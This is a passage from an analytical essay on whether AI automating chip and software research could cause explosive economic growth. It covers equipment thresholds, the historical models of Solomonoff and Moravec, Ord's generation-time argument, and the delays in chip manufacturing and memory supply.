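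Their model has no separate chip sector, but its parameters imply returns that can be compared with those used for chips. For machine productivity, r is about 1.4 in the business simulation and 3.3 in the computer simulation. The second value is close to the lower estimates for chips measured in computation per dollar. Even with returns that high throughout the economy, the explosion takes about four decades. This result challenges expectations of a fast explosion more than it challenges the explosion condition, which does not specify timing.

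The historical data behind the simulations are weak. Jones and Tonetti asked an AI research tool from OpenAI to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. They found that in private business, machines had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. When they halved the AI tool's automation rate, that minimum fell to 0.1 points. In their approximate formula for the strength of the feedback, a value above one implies an explosion. Halving the automation rate lowers the value from about 1 to 0.6 for private business and from about 2 to 1.1 for computers. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary.

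Charles Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of these bottlenecks. The evidence on elasticities can't establish this for a single field such as chip research, where nobody has measured how well AI labour substitutes for human labour. But his conclusion is a good reason not to assume that acceleration beginning at the 20% threshold for chips would necessarily continue.

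### Test wafers, pilot lines and lithography machines

Even if AI could do every task that chip researchers do now, it would still need equipment. Process engineers test new manufacturing steps on wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips, and develop complete processes on pilot lines, which are small production lines for experiments. They also need lithography machines. Simulation can replace some of these experiments, but engineers still have to check whether real wafers behave as predicted.

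Labour accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of US chip research, according to official figures, and equipment is only part of the rest. Materials and supplies made up 9% of the $40.8 billion that chip makers spent on their own research in 2020, while equipment charged directly to the research budget made up less than 1%, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company*. The cost of longer-lasting equipment appears as depreciation, which was 7% in the wider computer and electronics industry. Other costs include leases, licence fees and purchased services.

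These averages probably understate the importance of equipment in manufacturing research because they include chip design, where engineers work mostly on computers. Companies may also run some experiments on ordinary production lines and record the cost as manufacturing rather than research. An equipment share of 35% is therefore a reasonable starting point for chip research as a whole, and 50% is plausible for process research.

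Davidson and colleagues state only that including equipment in research means less automation is needed for explosive growth. They do not calculate the new thresholds, but these follow from adding equipment to the model's equations. Let γ be the share of equipment and other conventional capital in research costs:

research effort = equipment^γ × (effective research labour)^(1−γ)

The historical r of 5 already covers both inputs, so it applies to this combined effort. In steady growth:

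growth of hardware quality = r × [(1 − γ) × f × growth of AI labour + γ × growth of equipment]

If AI works only in chip research, better chips do not raise output in the model, and equipment budgets keep growing at their old pace. Only the first part of the bracket then belongs to the feedback loop, so growth is explosive if f is greater than:

1 / ((1 − γ) × r)

With γ at 0.5 and r at 5, the threshold is 40%, twice as high as without equipment.

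The result reverses when AI automates the same share of every sector, because output then grows with AI labour and pays for more equipment. The last column of the table assumes that equipment has the same share in all three kinds of research and that its budget grows in proportion to output.

| Share of equipment in research (γ) | Threshold, chip research alone | Threshold, all four sectors |
|---|---|---|
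| 0% | 20% | 13% |
| 20% | 25% | 12% |
| 35% | 31% | 11% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% |

The threshold for all four sectors falls because equipment contributes without further automation. Suppose γ is 0.5 and AI does 10% of the tasks everywhere. A 1% increase in AI labour raises chip research effort by 0.05% through the automated tasks. It also raises output by about 0.17%, and the extra equipment this buys raises chip research effort by another 0.09%. More of the gain comes through equipment than through AI doing research.

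The need for equipment changes the ranking of the sectors. If research needed no equipment, a percentage point of automation would count five times as much in chip research as in production. At a γ of 0.35, chip research has a weight of 3.3 and production has a weight of 3.8. At 0.5, the weights are 2.5 and 5.5. If only chip research needs equipment, production overtakes it at a γ of 0.4 instead of about 0.31. With the official cost figures, the two sectors therefore count about equally.

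The high returns in chips still explain much of this result, since at a γ of 0.5 more than 60% of production's weight comes from the additional chip equipment bought with higher output. Chip research also employs far fewer people than production. Even at a γ of 0.35, automating one chip researcher's work adds roughly a thousand times as much to the explosion condition as automating one production worker's.

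But it may be hard to benefit quickly from the lower threshold for all four sectors, because the equipment takes time to build. That threshold also depends on companies being able to buy more equipment at a steady price. If a surge in demand made lithography machines more expensive, a 1% larger budget would buy less than 1% more equipment.

These calculations also assume that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of equipment. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between researchers and equipment, and an equipment share of 35%, unlimited free AI labour would make chip research at most 2.9 times as fast with the same equipment. If companies used all the money saved on wages to buy more equipment, the maximum would be about eight times.

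AI could raise these limits by choosing more informative experiments or designing better test equipment. The historical data already counts research by equipment makers as chip research, so the r of 5 includes some of those gains. Getting much more out of each wafer would be especially valuable, because it would let AI labour grow for longer before equipment limited research.

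## How fast the chip feedback loop can turn

The explosion condition shows whether growth would keep accelerating, but not how soon the effects would be large. One economy above the threshold could change dramatically in five years and another in fifty. The timing depends on how fast technology is improving at the start, how far above the threshold the economy is, and how long an improvement takes to lead to more AI labour. For chips, that delay is usually years.

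### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

The idea that AI could speed up Moore's law is more than forty years old. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the price of computing halves every four years and that this pace is proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the price halves every two years, so the same money buys still more artificial ones. Ord retells the idea as a series in which the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second one year and the third half a year, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

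Solomonoff's own dates depend on spending. His model has two equations, in which the research community includes both people and machines:

yearly increase in the research community = spending × computing power per dollar

growth rate of computing power per dollar = constant × size of the research community

If a year's spending at the starting price buys AI equivalent to the whole human community, the model reaches infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold lengthens the wait less than fivefold because computing keeps getting cheaper in the meantime. Sandberg (2009) points out in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that these years are counted only from when machines reach nearly human ability.

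Solomonoff did not expect growth to become literally infinite, but he thought the research community could well grow at least 100-fold in the 11-year case, provided that engineers kept finding new technologies to replace old ones, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes. His model leaves out diminishing returns, however. It assumes that a research community of constant size would halve the price of computing every four years forever, whereas the chip industry needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep Moore's law going.

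Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, added people to the model. They contribute to progress at a steady pace, while computers contribute in proportion to their speed. The result looks like ordinary Moore's law for a long time, so the trend gives very little warning before computer speed becomes infinite. That happens about three and a half ordinary doubling times after computers contribute a tenth as much as people, or seven years if a doubling takes two, and only one doubling time after they contribute as much as people.

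Moravec considered these equations too optimistic, because new discoveries often make older ones obsolete. He found that with much weaker feedback, technology still reached infinity, though possibly much later. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), the yearly gain in technology is proportional to its current level raised to a power slightly above one. Lowering that power from 1.1 to 1.01 makes the time to reach infinity ten times as long.

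The law of motion gives a similar result for chips. If AI does all the research and λ is one, the time to infinity is:

1 / ((1 − β) × starting growth rate)

With the historical values for chips, a β of 0.2 and growth of 35% a year, the equation reaches infinity in about 3.6 years. The first doubling takes a year and a half, and the fifth takes two months. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, so one started on the first day would open at about the time the equation reaches infinity.

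### The dates in the 2026 simulation

Davidson and colleagues simulated how long growth takes to become infinite when AI does only part of the work. At the start, software improves by 110% a year (compounded continuously, so it roughly triples) and chips improve by 37%. The automated shares of the work then jump once and stay at their new level. The table compares the dates when growth becomes infinite with the sum of the four terms in the explosion condition.

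| Tasks AI does after the jump | Sum of the four terms | Time until growth becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 years |
| 80% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.13 | about 16 years |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 years |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 years |

(The text of the paper swaps the dates for 15% and 20%, but the caption of its figure has them the right way round.)

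Automating 20% of every sector gives the highest sum, but it takes three years longer than fully automating software research because software responds faster. A field speeds up when its research effort grows faster than its ideas get harder to find. Just after the jump, better software and better chips together increase AI labour by about 147% a year. If AI does all the software research, effort there also grows by 147% a year, while ideas get harder to find at a rate of 110% a year, so the pace of software progress starts rising by 37% a year. In chip research, where AI does 5% of the tasks, effort grows only about 7 percentage points faster than before, so the pace rises by about 7% a year.

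The 37% is the rate at which chips improve. With an r of one, the software loop by itself only keeps software progress at a constant pace, and any acceleration must come from more or better hardware. If chips kept improving by 37% a year, software progress would be about nine times as fast after six years and would keep accelerating, but it would never become infinite. The simulation reaches infinity in six years because the other sectors accelerate too, and chip research contributes most of their feedback. So even the scenario that looks like a software explosion requires chips improved by AI to be in use within six years.

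Several of the simulation's assumptions make its dates earlier. It has no delays, so a discovery in chip research immediately improves the chips that companies can buy. It uses investment rates that Davidson and colleagues call unrealistic. It also starts from balanced growth, which assumes that software and chips could keep improving at their recent pace without automation. Recent software progress has relied on the leading AI companies expanding their staff two- to threefold a year. If that expansion slowed, part of the new AI labour would only make up for the slower growth in staff.

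Automation also takes time to spread, though in software research it is spreading quickly. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic on how much of its research and development AI carries out by itself, with people giving only general direction. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. The automated share in the model is a different measure, which depends on costs. One simplification, however, makes the model's dates too late. Its automated shares stop rising after the jump, while real AI systems would probably take over more tasks as they improved.

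### Better designs, better processes and more chips

AI could increase the supply of computing power by improving chip designs, improving the process that makes transistors, or helping to build more factories. Forethought counts design and process research as chip technology because it treats both as mental work. But process research also needs physical experiments, so its delays are closer to those of building a factory.

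| Change | What has to happen before it adds computing power | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Better chip design | Design, first samples, testing, volume production | 1.5 to 3 years |
| Better manufacturing process | Trials on wafers, new equipment, then one to two years of reducing defects | 3 to 5 years |
| More chips from an existing process | Construct a factory, install and test the machines | 2 to 4 years |
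| Successor to today's most advanced lithography | Develop a new kind of machine and its suppliers | decades |

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip reached tape-out in nine months, which is close to the fast end for chip design. Manufacturing takes longer to speed up. A batch of advanced wafers goes through thousands of steps over months, and engineers can't see some defects until the batch is finished. An advanced lithography machine arrives 12 to 18 months after a chipmaker orders it. If design takes nine months and everything after it takes 15, AI that designed chips instantly would only cut the cycle from 24 months to 15.

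Besides shortening the design stage, AI could put far more research into each design. Every new generation of chips could then be a bigger improvement than the last, even though the delay limits how often new generations arrive.

New designs also have to spread through the stock of chips in use. This now happens quickly because the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so about 70% of it is less than a year old. If the stock grew by only 40% a year, less than 30% would be that new, and a better design would take much longer to have its full effect. Building more factories therefore also shortens the feedback loop for better designs.

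Some early models assumed that producing more machines would be easy. Sandberg describes one from the late 1990s by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machine intelligence makes the economy double within months. This is partly because manufacturers can build more machines when demand rises, whereas people take years to grow up.

The shortage of memory chips in late 2026 is evidence against such a quick response. AI systems need large amounts of memory, and memory makers have customers and money. SK Hynix, one of the largest, had record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion but expects the shortage to last until 2030, as Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. Samsung and SK Hynix are both investing more in factories, but *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) reports that increasingly complex manufacturing limits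 how quickly the new capacity can start production.

Their American competitor Micron is in a similar position. Swain (2026) reports in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* that most of its 2027 supply already has buyers. Customers are getting only about half of the DRAM they ask for, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026). Micron is adding a factory in Hiroshima, but it doesn't plan to move the equipment in until the second half of 2028.

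These forecasts come from companies that benefit when buyers expect high prices, and not everyone shares them. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, July 2026) describes investors' concern that record data-centre spending could end in oversupply, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity. The same long delays could cause a glut, since companies that order factories during a shortage may all start production after demand has changed.

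In the growth model, a shortage that doubles the price of memory lowers hardware quality even if engineers are improving chips as fast as ever, because the same money buys less computation. The model's economic feedback loop then weakens for several years, because part of the extra spending on AI goes into higher prices instead of more computing power. The returns to chip research may still be high. Research that reduced the memory an AI system needs would be especially valuable during a shortage, and software could achieve some of that reduction without waiting for a factory.

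### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter cycles

The equations so far assume that every small gain instantly contributes to further progress. In August 2026, Ord replaced this continuous process with separate steps. He calls the time taken by one trip round a feedback loop its "generation time", as in the study of populations and epidemics. He proved that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period. The technology must also improve without limit, but the gain from each trip need not grow.

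Suppose the first trip takes three years. If the second takes a quarter as long as the first, the third a ninth, the fourth a sixteenth, and so on, infinitely many trips take a total of 4.9 years. If the second instead takes half as long as the first, the third a third, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total grows without limit. The first hundred trips take about 16 years and the first 10,000 about 29. Moravec had found essentially the same dividing line between finite and unlimited total time for successive generations of computers.

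If each trip around the feedback loop takes some minimum time, growth can't become infinite by any given date, however large the gain from each trip, because only a limited number of trips can happen before then. This almost certainly applies to chips. As long as each new generation has to go through a factory, no amount of AI labour can cut the time between generations to zero.

Growth could still be extremely fast. Suppose each trip around the loop makes chips twice as good, and the trips take three years, 18 months, nine months and then the minimum of six months each. If the trip times kept halving with no minimum, chips would become infinitely good after six years. With the minimum, they would be about 4,000 times as good after ten years, compared with 32 times if they kept doubling every two years as they do today. Later growth would be exponential, with chips doubling in quality every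 six months.

If the gain from each trip also kept increasing, growth would remain faster than exponential even with trips of a fixed length. Doubling time can therefore fall while the generation time stays the same. For example, by Forethought's figures, the human population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million but about 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. The age at which people have children changed far less.

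Ord expects progress in an explosion to speed up while AI shortens the generation time, continue at a high but constant percentage rate once the loop can get no shorter, and finally level off near some other limit. Short-term measurements could not show which path a technology was on. A technology whose monthly growth rate rose from 10% to 20% to 30%, and kept gaining ten points a month, would never reach infinity in finite time, but its first three months could look like the start of a curve that does.

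The explosion condition is still a useful test of whether progress accelerates. Ord's result mainly undermines the predicted dates, especially for chips. Under the law of motion, progress would reach infinity in 3.6 years if AI did all chip research, but a new design could go through the feedback loop only once or twice in that time.

### Fast software loops and slow chip loops

The software feedback loop can turn much faster. Chan and colleagues note that a company can use an improved AI system in its own research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Ord's examples range from seconds for redesigning a scaffold (the program that directs an AI model's work) to months for designing a better pretraining process. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. A model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold would probably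 soon run out of improvements unless the model itself also got better.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives a formula that helps compare short loops with strong ones. When AI does all the research in a field, an extra improvement leads to further improvements r times as large after one trip round the loop. More research effort can bring these further improvements sooner, but the extra improvement cannot grow more than r-fold in the time one trip takes. The table shows this limit for several loops.

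| Loop | r | Time for one trip | Fastest possible growth of an extra improvement in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.2 | 1 month | 8.9-fold |
| Software | 1.2 | 3 months | 2.1-fold |
| Software | 0.8 | any | it shrinks |
| Chips | 5 | 3 years | 1.7-fold |
| Chips | 5 | 5 years | 1.4-fold |
| Chips | 2 | 3 years | 1.3-fold |

A software loop with a modest r can therefore grow faster than a chip loop with a very high one. These are upper limits for a field where research is already very fast. At recent rates of progress, the same model gives growth of only about 15% a year both for software with three-month trips and for chips with an r of 5 and three-year trips. The software loop can speed up more from there because its trips are much shorter.

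The chip loop is less likely to die out than the software loop. For software, a drop in r from 1.2 to 0.8 is well within the uncertainty and would turn growing improvements into shrinking ones. Lowering r from 5 to 2 for chips would slow the loop without stopping it. For the same reason, Forethought considered chip technology more likely than software to keep accelerating under full automation.

The two loops would also affect each other. Suppose a software explosion makes AI 100 times as efficient within a couple of years and then stalls, while AI does 20% of the tasks in chip research. The extra AI labour raises research effort in chips about 2.5-fold. If new discoveries take three years to reach products, the chips on sale stay on their old trend for those three years. If β is 0.2 and chips hit no physical limit, they would be about ten times as good as on their old trend ten years after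 the software explosion, and eventually about 100 times as good, even though software had stopped improving long before.
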